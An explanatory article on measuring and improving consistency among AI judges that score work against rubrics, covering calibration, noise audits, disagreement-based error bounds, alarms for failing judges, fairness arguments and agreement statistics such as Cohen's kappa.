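# Consistency between AI judges: measuring and improving whether several AI agents apply the same standard

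## What does it mean for several AI judges to apply the same standard?

An AI judge is a language model, or an agent built on one, that gives a verdict or a score on a piece of work, such as a student's essay, a chatbot's answer, a website comment, or a record of another agent's actions. Organisations that need many verdicts often run several judges on the same job. The judges apply the same standard if a piece of work gets the same verdict whichever of them handles it. Educational testers faced this problem with human essay markers long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their field.

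In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), three AI models judged chatbot replies against the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Each judge (Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the complete document, the request and the reply, and labelled the reply "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". In one case, a parent had asked for a home science curriculum that would leave out evolution and climate change and still prepare the children for college. The chatbot supplied a detailed outline without the two topics, along with a mild remark about the value of a well-rounded education. o3 judged the reply compliant because the request was permissible and the outline contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it non-compliant because deliberately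 leaving out two well-established theories violates the document's requirement of factual accuracy.

The Model Spec doesn't settle whether a deliberate omission makes a reply unfactual, so each judge had to decide for itself. Both read the same text and cited passages to support their verdicts, so neither verdict looks like a careless mistake. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the document, and fewer to oversight or error.

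### Cases, rubrics and reference labels

The curriculum reply is a *case*, meaning one thing to judge. The three models are a *panel*. The Model Spec serves as a *rubric*, the written criteria that a judge receives, though most rubrics are much shorter. In a typical one, from *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the judge gives a score from 0 to 100 for correctness, instruction following, relevance and completeness, clarity and coherence, and respect for writing constraints. A description explains what each band of about twenty points means.

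A *reference label* is the verdict that counts as correct for a case. A sum or a multiple-choice question has a correct answer that can serve as the label. For most other work, people supply the label, and how well a judge appears to perform can depend heavily on which people. SummEval, a public dataset, contains two sets of human ratings for the same 1,600 summaries, one from three experts and one from five crowdworkers. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a single AI judge's scores with both sets. The scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers', where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The crowdworkers' pooled ratings were reliable, so they were not simply guessing, but they seem to have been rating something different from what the experts rated.

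AI judges now do this work in several places:

- **Benchmarks.** HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversation, has a separate set of criteria for each sample, as *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, and a model decides which criteria an answer meets.
- **Training.** Developers turn judges' verdicts into rewards. According to Zhang and colleagues, language models supply much of the signal that trains other models to follow documents like the Model Spec, so one judge's reading of an unclear rule can end up in another model's behaviour.
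- **Moderation.** Models rate comments for hatefulness and similar properties.
- **Compliance checks.** In *SpecEval* (2025), model judges test whether chatbots' replies obey their developers' own published rules. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), they decide whether the policy documents that a medical agent cites really support what it did.

### The written rule and the applied standard

Two AI judges can use the same written rubric and still apply different standards. A judge's standard is where it actually draws the line, and the only way to find that is to look at its verdicts.

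In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) gave nine language models a ten-question survey that 11,143 people had used to rate social media comments. The questions ranged from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. Although the questions were identical, the models differed in how readily they chose the more hateful answer, and all nine chose it more readily than the median person. The gap between models and people also varied across the survey. The models tended to be reluctant to choose the more hateful answers on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, apparently because they read those questions literally, but they applied the general label "hate speech" more freely than their other answers would predict.

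AI judges that flag similar shares of replies do not necessarily apply the same standard, because they may flag different replies. Across 5,000 replies in the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Although the totals for o3 and Gemini were only one point apart, the two models disagreed on about 23% of the replies. Claude flagged the most replies overall but was not always the strictest judge. When a chatbot was asked to explain how a bank scores loan applicants and gave a simplified teaching example, Claude passed the reply, while o3 failed it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice.

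Zhang and colleagues conclude that no judge was consistently strict or lenient. This is right about individual cases, but a gap of about twelve points over 5,000 replies surely also reflects some general difference in strictness. A judge's steady tendency to score low is usually called *severity*, and the disagreement that remains after correcting for it is *judge-by-case disagreement*. The distinction matters because shifting a judge's scores by a constant can correct for severity but can't reconcile two judges that each fail a different third of the replies.

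### Three meanings of "calibration"

People who try to get judges to apply the same standard often call this "calibrating" the judges. The word has at least three established meanings, and papers on AI judges use all of them.

In forecasting and machine learning, calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy. When a well-calibrated judge gives verdicts with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, uses the word in roughly this way for medical chatbots that keep giving firm answers when half of the user's last message is missing. Judges that are well calibrated in this sense can still disagree. Suppose two judges each claim 80% confidence on every case in a pass-or-fail task, and each is right 80% of the time. If they never make a mistake on the same case, they will contradict each other on 40% of the cases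 while both remain perfectly calibrated.

In the science of measurement, calibration has two steps, according to *Calibration*, a lexicon entry from the US standards institute NIST. The first is to establish how an instrument's readings relate to the known values of measurement standards, and the second is to use that relation to convert later readings into results. Calibrating an AI judge this way means having it score cases with settled reference labels, finding, for example, that its scores are eight points too low, and adding eight points to its later scores.

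In educational testing, calibration means bringing raters into line with one another and with a scoring guide, and keeping them there. *Calibration of Essay Readers* (Braun, 1986) already applied the word to human markers, and reports an experiment on the sources of unreliability in examination scoring. In the US national assessment of school pupils, according to NCES's *Calibration*, the trainer picks 10 to 20 papers after any sustained break in scoring, including lunch, and every scorer marks the same set. The concern is drift, which Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, define as change in how raters interpret and use criteria that have not themselves changed. Raters who know the subject can still drift. ETS (2010), which runs the GRE, holds that raters also need training in the specific procedure for each question,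 so that everyone applies the rubric the same way every time.

Calibration between AI judges is calibration in this last sense. It means adjusting judges, rules or scores until the same case gets the same verdict whichever judge decides it. One way to do this is to match every judge to a common reference, because judges that all match the same reference also match each other. Another is to match the judges directly to one another, but then they may all share the same error. Three bathroom scales will agree if you set each one with a known weight, but they will also agree if you set two of them to copy the third, even if the third is wrong by two kilograms.

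*CalibratedRubric* (2026) comes close to the copying method. Its "judge calibration" uses no human labels at all. For each criterion in a rubric it counts the cases on which every judge on the panel gave the same verdict, and computes

$$\frac{1 + n_{\text{agree}}}{2 + n_{\text{total}}}.$$

A criterion with unanimous verdicts on 17 of 20 cases scores 18/22, or 0.82, and passes a cut-off of 0.80, while one with unanimous verdicts on 12 of 20 scores 0.59 and is dropped. This changes only the questions the judges answer. On a test set called JudgmentBench, it raised agreement with human verdicts from 0.604 to 0.743. The judges still said yes more often than people did, in 55.6% to 62.9% of cases compared with 47.1%.

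### Judges who agree and are wrong

*Reliability* is how closely another judge, or another run, would reproduce a score. *Validity* is how well the score reflects the quality it is supposed to measure, and a panel can have either one without the other.

Afrasyab's medical study contains a clear example. Afrasyab cut the latter half of the user's final message from 50 health conversations, collected answers from four chatbots, and asked four judges from four different companies whether each answer dealt properly with the missing information, by admitting the gap, qualifying its advice or asking a question. Two independent clinicians then labelled a sample of 50 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. All four judges had passed 31 of these. The stricter clinician rejected eight of the 31 and the more lenient one rejected five. These numbers are imprecise, because the sample is small and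 the clinicians agreed on only 74% of it. But even by the more lenient clinician's labels, about one in six of the answers that all four judges passed was unsafe in the way the judges were meant to detect.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal reasoning. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, three AI judges agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against roughly 0.1, on scales that discount agreement by chance). The models agreed on a pattern that the annotators did not share. The annotators disagreed less than their figure suggests, because their scores were within one point of each other on a five-point scale about nine times in ten, and coefficients of this type can be low even then. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives a starker example. It examines 83 confident mistakes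 by a judging model named Jev, and the median verdict of three large language models repeated Jev's wrong answer on all 83.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn the distinction into something one can measure. Their comparison is with a thermometer welded to a single reading, which is wonderfully consistent and tells nobody the temperature. Write $J(x)$ for the verdict on a case $x$, and $Tx$ for the same case after an edit $T$. Then there are two quantities to estimate:

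$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \quad \text{over edits that leave the correct verdict alone,}$$

$$R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \quad \text{over edits that change it.}$$

A good judge has both $S$ and $R$ near 1. The welded thermometer has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on deciding whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They used harmless edits, such as reordering the clauses, and harmful ones, such as turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins. Human annotators confirmed that the harmful edits changed the right answer. With the judges' thresholds set so that $S$ was at least 0.90, $S$ came out at 0.945 and $R$ at 0.319. The verdicts nearly always stayed the same after harmless edits, but they also stayed the same after about two-thirds of the harmful ones. This is one rather subtle task, and the same judges might notice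 more on others. Still, Chen and colleagues also prove that neither number limits the other, so making a judge steadier doesn't guarantee that it will become more sensitive to what it is meant to judge.

### One judge against itself

So far the comparison has been between judges. A judge can also disagree with itself. Language models usually pick their words with an element of chance, and the same model may pass a case in the morning and fail it in the afternoon with nothing changed in between. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* has each of two judges score every response three times and reports the share of responses with three identical scores. (A judge that answered 70 to everything would get 100%, so this too is a measure that the welded thermometer passes.)

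Small changes in presentation can also change a judge's ratings. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their ten questions, GPT-OSS 120B became roughly half as likely to move its rating up a step towards the hateful end. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges* describes a related effect, in which a judge's verdict on one criterion depends on which other criteria it scores in the same pass. For practical purposes, then, a judge is a model together with its prompt and settings, so the same model with a rearranged prompt may be a different judge.

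If two judges each grade a case once and disagree, they may hold different standards, or one of them might have graded the case differently on a second try. Having each judge grade the same case several times separates these two sorts of inconsistency. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, five judges each grade every record three times. The spread among one judge's three grades shows how consistent that judge is with itself, and a difference between judges well beyond that spread means that they grade differently. For the part of the test that checks policy citations, this spread was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is small enough to ignore for most purposes.

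### The noise audit

Human professionals are also inconsistent. *Noise*, an article for managers by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), reports that when pathologists assessed the severity of the same biopsies twice, their ratings correlated at only 0.61. The article defines *noise* as unwanted variability in judgement, within a person or between people. It describes a way to measure this, the *noise audit*, in which several professionals judge identical cases separately and someone compares the results.

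The noise index for two employees is the difference between their valuations of the same case, divided by the average of the two. If they value a case at $600 and $1,000, the difference is $400, the average is $800, and the index is 50%. The overall index is the average across all pairs. To make the exercise a fair test, managers at the firms wrote realistic case files, all the participants worked on the same day, and none of them knew that the study was about reliability.

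The best-known audit took place at a large insurance company in 2015. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'*, report that 48 underwriters set premiums for the same risks from realistic summaries. Executives at the company expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55% of the pair's average premium, so one underwriter might quote $7,250 and another $12,750. Their book, *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, as quoted by Econlib, gives the 55% as a median and adds that the median guess of 828 executives from a variety of industries was also 10%. The insurer's claims adjusters differed slightly less, by a median of 43%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* (2021).

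These percentages come from the authors' own work with unnamed firms, so they are hard for outsiders to check, but other research supports the general picture. In a 1981 study, 208 US federal judges considered the same 16 cases. The mean sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by more than 3.5 years on average.

An insurer can run a noise audit without knowing the right premium. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to seeing how scattered the shots on a target are after the bull's-eye has been erased. Not needing the right answer makes the audit easier to run, but it also means the audit measures only reliability. If every underwriter in the office priced flood risk at half of what it should be, the audit would show no noise.

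The 2016 article recommends replacing human judgement with algorithms where possible, because a formula always returns the same output for the same input. AI judges don't quite fit that description, since their judgements vary between runs and from model to model. But they are far easier to audit than people. The professionals in the 2016 article spent about half a day on two to four cases each. Afrasyab had four AI judges score 200 saved answers, and describes this as inexpensive because it only meant scoring stored text again.

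## Why does disagreement between judges count against trusting them?

Most people would trust AI judges less if an audit showed that they often contradict each other. They might give any of three reasons, each of which depends on an assumption that sometimes fails. The first is that when two judges disagree, at least one must be wrong. The second is that scores a second judge can't reproduce can't follow the real quality of the work very closely. The third is that it is unfair if somebody's result depends on which judge happened to get the case. Even together, these reasons don't show that any particular judge is bad.

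### The least error that a disagreement implies

Suppose every case has exactly one right verdict. When two judges give different verdicts on a case, at most one of them is right, so there is at least one error. Write $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the shares of cases that the two judges get wrong, and $d_{12}$ for the share on which they differ. Since every disagreement adds at least one error to the combined total,

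$$e_1 + e_2 \geq d_{12}.$$

In the Model Spec study, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on about 23% of the replies. If each reply has a single correct label, at least one of the two models mislabelled about 11.5% or more of them, however the models work and whether or not their mistakes are related. A company that requires 90% accuracy from every judge would therefore know, without any reference labels, that at least one of these two had failed.

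With three judges there are three such inequalities. If each pair disagrees on 30% of cases, adding the inequalities gives

$$2(e_1 + e_2 + e_3) \geq 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.90,$$

because each judge belongs to two pairs. The three error rates add up to at least 45%, so the average is at least 15%. For a panel of any size, the average error rate is at least half the average disagreement between pairs.

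If the verdicts are pass or fail, any case that isn't unanimous splits the panel two against one, which makes two disagreeing pairs. So 45% of the cases must be split. Each split contains at least one mistake among the three judges, so their average error rate is at least 15%. It is exactly 15% if the majority is right on every split case and the panel is right whenever it is unanimous. If the lone dissenter is right on every split case instead, the average rises to 30%. Mistakes that all three judges make together add to these rates, and counting disagreements cannot detect them.

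The bound also doesn't show which judge is bad. The 30% figures could come from three judges who are each wrong on a different 15% of cases. They could also come from one perfect judge and two who are each wrong on 30% of cases, with half of their mistakes in common, and any of the three could be the perfect one.

All of this assumes there is one right verdict. If a rubric allows more than one acceptable verdict on a case, two judges can disagree without either making a mistake.

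### An alarm that needs no answer key

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, turns this kind of reasoning into a test. If one model checks another's work, something has to check the checker, and a third model added to do that would need checking too. The proposed alarm avoids this regress by using only the judges' verdicts, without reference labels or information about what the cases contain.

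The user first sets the accuracy that every judge must reach for every label. A program then goes through every possibility for how many cases of each kind the unknown answer key contains. For each possibility, it checks whether all the judges could have reached that accuracy, given how often each of them used each label. If none of the possibilities allows this, at least one judge has fallen short and the alarm goes off.

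Corrada-Emmanuel's example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a public benchmark in which a grader reads two chatbots' answers and picks the first, the second or a tie. One of the two graders was the model GPT-4, and the other was the combined vote of the benchmark's creators. The answer key could have any of 351 make-ups. According to the published counts, the graders used the labels as follows:

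| | First answer | Second answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| The other grader | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Suppose each grader has to be right on more than two-thirds of the cases in which the first answer is better, and likewise for the cases in which the second is better and for ties. One grader picked the first answer only four times. Four out of six is exactly two-thirds, which is not enough, so the answer key can contain at most five cases in which the first answer is better. By the same reasoning, it can contain at most 14 cases in which the second answer is better, because one grader picked the second answer only ten times, and at most four ties. These limits add up to 23 cases, but there are 25, so at least one grader misses the requirement whatever the correct answers are.

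The alarm does not go off when the required accuracy is two-thirds or lower. Both graders could be right on at least two-thirds of the cases of each kind if the answer key had six, 15 and four cases of the three kinds. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm goes off at much lower requirements, 50% in this paper and 46% in a longer one, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025). Those figures can't be right, since the same key satisfies both requirements. The method is sound, but less sensitive than the papers suggest.

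The test is also weak because it establishes only how good the judges could be. When Corrada-Emmanuel compared the graders with a vote of human experts, one grader was right on only one of the seven ties. The counts alone could never have shown accuracy that low.

Two judges can also disagree on every comparison and still have identical totals. For example, each might label ten comparisons as a win for the first answer and ten as ties, but they never give the same comparison the same label. The alarm doesn't go off because the totals match. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that comparing their verdicts case by case would reveal the problem. The simple error bound also reveals it, because judges who disagree on every case must have error rates that add up to at least 100%.

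The longer paper compares the device to a smoke alarm, which can't locate the fire or put it out. Like the error bound, the device doesn't identify the failing judge, and it never triggers when the judges agree. It also assumes that a correct answer key exists. If no key would let all the judges meet the requirement, one of them may be bad, or the questions may have no settled answers.

That possibility also matters for human labels. The human experts on MT-Bench agreed with each other about 80% of the time. By the error bound, two experts who agree that often can't both be more than 90% accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes that researchers who build an answer key from disagreeing experts should always report how accurate those experts could be, given their disagreements. This seems a good idea, and it would take almost no work.

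### The ceiling on validity

When judges give scores instead of verdicts, small differences are normal and it makes little sense to call each one an error. Educational testers have a different argument for this situation, which goes back to work by Charles Spearman in 1904. They treat an observed score $X$ as the sum of two parts,

$$X = T + E,$$

where $T$ is the score that the judge would give on average over many repetitions, and $E$ is random error unrelated to $T$. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from $T$:

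$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}.$$

The correlation between $X$ and $T$ is therefore $\sqrt{\rho}$. If the random error is also unrelated to the real quality of the work, the score can't correlate with that quality more strongly than this. For the pathologists whose repeated biopsy ratings correlated at only 0.61, a single rating can correlate with the real severity of the disease at no more than $\sqrt{0.61}$, or about 0.78, however skilled they are.

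People often apply the formula to two different judges, using the correlation $r$ between their scores as the reliability. If $r$ is 0.49, neither judge's scores can correlate with the truth at more than 0.70. But this also assumes that the judges are equally good and that their errors are independent, so that knowing one judge's error on a case would not help predict the other's.

Without the first assumption, $r$ is the product of the two judges' correlations with the truth. An $r$ of 0.49 could come from two judges at 0.70, or from an excellent judge at 0.98 and a poor one at 0.50. As with the error bound, the disagreement shows that at least one judge has a problem, but not which one.

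Independence is the more doubtful assumption for AI judges, and when their errors are shared, the ceiling is too high. Suppose that 40% of the variation in each judge's scores comes from real quality, 40% from a shared bias toward long answers, and 20% from the judge's own random error. The two judges' scores then correlate at 0.80, which puts the ceiling on each judge's correlation with quality at 0.89, but the actual correlation is only 0.63.

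Errors that pull in opposite directions have the reverse effect. If one judge rewards length and the other punishes it, they agree less than their real validity would suggest, and the usual ceiling is too strict. For two equally valid judges, the ceiling that holds whatever their errors are like is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + r}{2}}.$$

With $r$ at 0.49, this gives 0.86 instead of 0.70. So a low correlation between judges limits how good they can be, but without independence, by considerably less than the textbook formula implies.

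Correlations also ignore constant differences in severity. If one judge gives every essay ten points less than another, their scores correlate perfectly and the ceiling is 1. Students who get the stricter judge may still feel that their grades are unfair.

### Like cases and lenient judges

In the example of three pass-or-fail judges, the panel splits on 45% of cases. If the organisation assigns each case to one judge at random, the outcome of nearly half the cases depends partly on which judge is assigned. If people can choose their judge, or resubmit until they get a different one, they can get a pass on every one of those cases, even if no judge is lenient in general. In the Model Spec study, the chatbot that left evolution out of the science curriculum would have benefited from having o3 as its judge, while the one that gave a simplified account of loan scoring would have benefited from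 having Claude.

When judges disagree, the natural complaint is that they should treat like cases alike. In *The Empty Idea of Equality*, the law professor Peter Westen argues that this principle has no content of its own. To apply it, we first need a standard that settles which cases are alike and how to treat them, and once we have that standard, we can apply it to each case directly. If a reply complies with the rubric, a judge that fails it is wrong, even if every other judge fails it too. On this view, a person whose reply was wrongly failed should complain that it meets the rubric, and how other people's replies were judged is irrelevant.

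Equal treatment isn't enough. *The Substance of Equality* (Waldron, 1991), a review of Westen's later book on the subject, repeats the philosopher William Frankena's example of a ruler who boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself. The ruler has treated everyone equally, but he has still acted unjustly. A panel that unanimously fails good work is open to the same criticism.

Chemerinsky's *In Defense of Equality* (1983) replied that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality by itself is insufficient. Chemerinsky argued that people still need the idea because nothing else explains why different treatment matters at all. Westen answered in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals* (1983) that emptiness is part of what the word "equality" means.

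*Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?* (Marmor, 2004) is the most useful contribution for judges who apply a rubric. It points out that if the relevant reasons fully determine two similar cases, they already lead to the same ruling, so the principle of treating like cases alike adds nothing. The principle can make a difference only where the reasons allow a range of rulings. Suppose any sentence from eight to twelve years would be appropriate for an armed robbery, and an earlier robber got ten. A second robber who gets twelve for an identical crime can complain only that the first got ten, not that twelve years is wrong in itself.

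The same thing can happen with scores. Suppose two students hand in equally good essays, the scoring guide would justify anything from 70 to 75 for either one, and the pass mark is 72. One marker gives the first student 74, and another gives the second student 71. Both scores are defensible, but the second student has failed because of the choice of marker.

We can see that this complaint is real by asking what would remedy it. Simons (2016), in *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice*, considers two equally guilty offenders whom a judge may sentence to anything between five and ten years. If one gets five and the other ten, the judge can cure the injustice by giving both the same sentence, whether that is five years, ten, or something in between. An offender who is legally entitled to five years and gets seven has a different kind of complaint, because only a five-year sentence would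 remedy it. Westen's analysis fits this second case well but has trouble with the first.

The fairness argument is therefore strongest where the error bound fails, in cases with several acceptable verdicts. Judges may disagree in these cases without any of them being wrong, but it can still be unfair that the result depends on the judge. When a case has only one right verdict, disagreement means that at least one judge is wrong, and people should object to that error rather than to the inconsistency itself.

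It is less clear how much this unfairness matters. Marmor thinks that uniform rulings help reassure people that a judge isn't biased against them, but that published reasons and a right of appeal may do this better. A biased judge can also nearly always find some difference between two cases to justify ruling differently. Marmor thinks predictability matters more in some areas than in others. Taxpayers should be able to work out the cost of a transaction in advance, but robbers have no similar claim to know their exact sentence. A company trying to build a chatbot that complies with a published rule seems closer to the taxpayer.

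Disagreement between judges also matters more when results are relative. Waldron gives the example of voting, where people care how much their vote counts compared with everyone else's. Competitive grading is similar. If a strict judge scores half the applicants for a scholarship and a lenient judge scores the other half, the strict judge's applicants will lose places, even if every score is within the acceptable range.

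### Trusting one judge while others dissent

Suppose an organisation has relied on one pass-or-fail judge for a year, then adds a second and finds that the two disagree on 40% of cases. Should it trust the first one less?

Philosophers discuss this kind of question as *peer disagreement*, meaning disagreement between people who have the same evidence and are about equally reliable. Justin (2025), in *More hope for conciliationism*, describes a case much like two judges with a rubric. Two equally good copy-editors check the same article against a rigorous style guide, under which there is usually only one correct way to edit a text. One confidently reports 76 mistakes, and the other finds 70. On the conciliatory view, both should become much less confident in their own count.

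The philosopher Adam Elga defends a strict version of this, the *equal weight view*. If two people seemed equally likely to be right before they disagreed, the disagreement itself gives neither of them a reason to favour their own side. Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the results. If one friend could reasonably be 70% sure of being right in each dispute, then after enough disputes that friend would have excellent evidence of being the better judge, just because the other kept disagreeing. This is absurd, but an organisation reasons the same way if it treats every clash with its established judge as the newcomer's mistake.

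In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), Thomas Kelly rejects the equal weight view as a general rule, arguing that it makes the original evidence irrelevant. Under that view, if one person is 80% confident of a hypothesis and the other 20%, they have to meet at 50%, even if the evidence clearly supports one of them. If the evidence supports only 30% confidence and two people misread it as supporting 70% and 90%, they will settle on 80% and count as reasonable. Kelly's alternative, the *total evidence view*, counts both the evidence and other people's judgments of it. A mathematician with a valid proof should become somewhat less sure when a colleague rejects it, but the proof remains strong evidence.

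Kelly agrees with Elga that opinions deserve equal weight when they are the only evidence, so the two disagree less about AI judges than one might expect. If two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees and there is no other evidence, neither owner should prefer their own. Someone who sees only the judges' verdicts is in the same position. If two pass-or-fail judges have equal error rates, each is right in exactly half of the cases they disagree on, however accurate they are overall. If the organisation had assumed that both judges were about 95% accurate, a disagreement rate of 40% shows that their average accuracy is at most 80%. Without a reason to blame the newcomer in particular, the organisation should trust both judges less.

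The organisation can do better by looking at the cases themselves. When one judge fails an answer for an arithmetic mistake, anyone can redo the sum. Kelly would give the result a lot of weight, whatever the other judge concluded.

It can also test a judge separately. Suppose people label a large random sample of cases and find that the first judge is wrong on 5% of them. This makes the error bound much more informative. The second judge disagrees with the first on 40% of cases, and the first judge's mistakes can account for at most 5 of those 40 percentage points. So the second judge is wrong on at least 35% of all cases, and the first is right on at least 87.5% of the disputed ones. This holds even if the judges' errors aren't independent. Elga's view gives the same answer as Kelly's here, because it demands equal weight only for judges who seemed equally reliable in the first place, and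 these two no longer seem equally reliable.

A judge therefore doesn't have to be consistent with other judges to be trusted. Consistency matters most when there is no independent check, and the lack of one is often why people use a panel of AI judges. Finding one good judge also doesn't remove the unfairness if the bad one keeps deciding cases.

A separate test also has limits, because its result holds only for the kinds of cases in the sample and only as far as the human labels are right. If people tested the first judge mostly on short answers, and its disputes with the second judge are mostly about long ones, the 5% figure may not apply to those disputes. It makes sense to have people label some of the disputed cases. This is also an efficient use of their time, since each label in a pass-or-fail dispute shows which judge was wrong.

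## Which statistics measure agreement, and what does each one miss?

The number of cases on which two judges differ gives a minimum for their total errors, but it is a poor measure of whether they apply the same standard. Two judges who pass nearly everything will seldom differ, even if they never fail the same case. Many coefficients adjust the raw count, but their values for the same verdicts can differ so much that the choice of coefficient determines whether the judges look consistent.

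### Raw agreement

Raw agreement, written $p_o$ for "observed", is the share of cases on which two judges give the same verdict. For a panel, this share is averaged over all pairs of judges. Raw agreement is easy to understand, and subtracting it from one gives the disagreement rate used in the error bound.

Suppose judges A and B mark two sets of 100 cases as pass or fail:

| | Both pass | Both fail | Only A passes | Only B passes | Raw agreement |
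|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 46 | 46 | 4 | 4 | 92% |
| Lopsided set | 90 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 92% |

In the balanced set, A fails 50 cases and B fails 46 of the same ones. In the lopsided set, A fails six cases and B fails only two of those. Raw agreement is 92% on both sets, but if the goal is to catch bad work, A and B are nearly interchangeable on the balanced set and mostly disagree on the lopsided one. Replacing B with a judge that passes everything would even raise raw agreement on the lopsided set to 94%.

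### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in 1960. Let $p_e$ be the agreement to expect if each judge kept the same overall pass rate but handed out verdicts without looking at the cases. If the judges pass shares $a$ and $b$ of the cases,

$$p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b), \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance given their pass rates, and negative when they agree less often than that.

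In the balanced set, both judges pass half the cases, so $p_e$ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.42/0.50, or 0.84. In the lopsided set, both pass 94%, so $p_e$ is $0.94^2 + 0.06^2$, or 0.887. The judges achieve only 0.033 of the 0.113 possible agreement above chance, so kappa is 0.29. The rubber stamp gets a kappa of exactly 0.

When one label is rare, kappa also depends on very few cases. If raw agreement stays at 92% and only the number of cases that both judges fail changes, kappa is −0.04 with no such cases, 0.16 with one, 0.29 with two and 0.39 with three. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.65 for the lopsided set, which is too wide to be much use, and 0.73 to 0.95 for the balanced set.

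Kappa also doesn't distinguish a difference in strictness from other kinds of disagreement. Suppose judge A passes 80 of 100 cases, and judge B passes 50 of those 80 and fails the other 50 cases. The judges could be ranking the cases identically but using different thresholds for passing. Their kappa is 0.40, the same as for two judges who each pass half the cases and disagree on 30, with 15 going each way. The two-by-two table shows the difference, because A passed and B failed all 30 cases on which they disagree.

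### The prevalence problem

The drop in kappa from 0.84 to 0.29 can happen without any change in the judges. Suppose A and B each give the right verdict on 95.8% of good cases and 95.8% of bad ones, and make their mistakes independently. Their expected results match the balanced set if half of the cases deserve to pass, and the lopsided set if 98% do. The same two judges can therefore have a high or low kappa depending on the *prevalence* of good work, meaning its share of the cases. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect in 1990, and it is now called the kappa paradox.

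Researchers who use AI judges disagree about whether kappa is suitable when most answers get the same label. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are imbalanced by design. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both kappa and raw agreement, since a low kappa may only mean that nearly every answer got the same label. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) chose kappa because most verdicts were likely to be negative, arguing that kappa handles imbalance well.

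Kappa is a bad measure of the judges if we want a property that stays the same from one set of cases to another, but it does describe how reliable their verdicts are in the set it was computed on. In the lopsided example, only two cases in 100 deserve to fail and A fails six, so about two-thirds of A's fail verdicts are mistakes, even though A is 95.8% accurate.

Not every gap between raw agreement and kappa comes from prevalence. We can check by solving the formula for chance agreement:

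$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa}.$$

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a dataset with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 as an example of one dominant category lowering kappa. These figures imply chance agreement of 0.51. Two balanced categories would give 0.50, so if the dataset had two categories, neither was dominant, and the gap between raw agreement and kappa is the normal effect of correcting for chance.

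### Fixed thresholds

Many studies judge their coefficient against fixed thresholds. The best-known come from Landis and Koch, who called a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged these bands were arbitrary but still recommended them as a guide. For Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, gives the conventional thresholds as 0.67 for acceptable agreement and 0.80 for good agreement.

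A and B would meet a threshold of 0.8 on the balanced set but not on the lopsided one. If two judges make independent mistakes and are as accurate on good cases as on bad ones, each needs to be right 94.7% of the time to reach a kappa of 0.8 when half of the cases deserve to pass, and 99.5% of the time when 98% do. A safety team looking for rare violations may want judges that good, but it should choose that standard deliberately, not just because 0.8 is customary.

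Naming the statistic that the threshold applies to matters even more. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) tested AI judges on reports about humanitarian emergencies. The project plan required agreement of at least 0.7 with a human author's labels but didn't name a statistic. All four judges passed on raw agreement, with scores of 0.79, 0.83, 0.86 and 0.91, but only one passed on kappa, where they scored 0.59, 0.62, 0.68 and 0.80.

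A threshold is easier to defend if it is based on how serious mistakes would be in the specific task, and if the lower end of the confidence interval has to reach it. Even for the balanced set, the lower end is below 0.8.

### Gwet's AC1 and AC2

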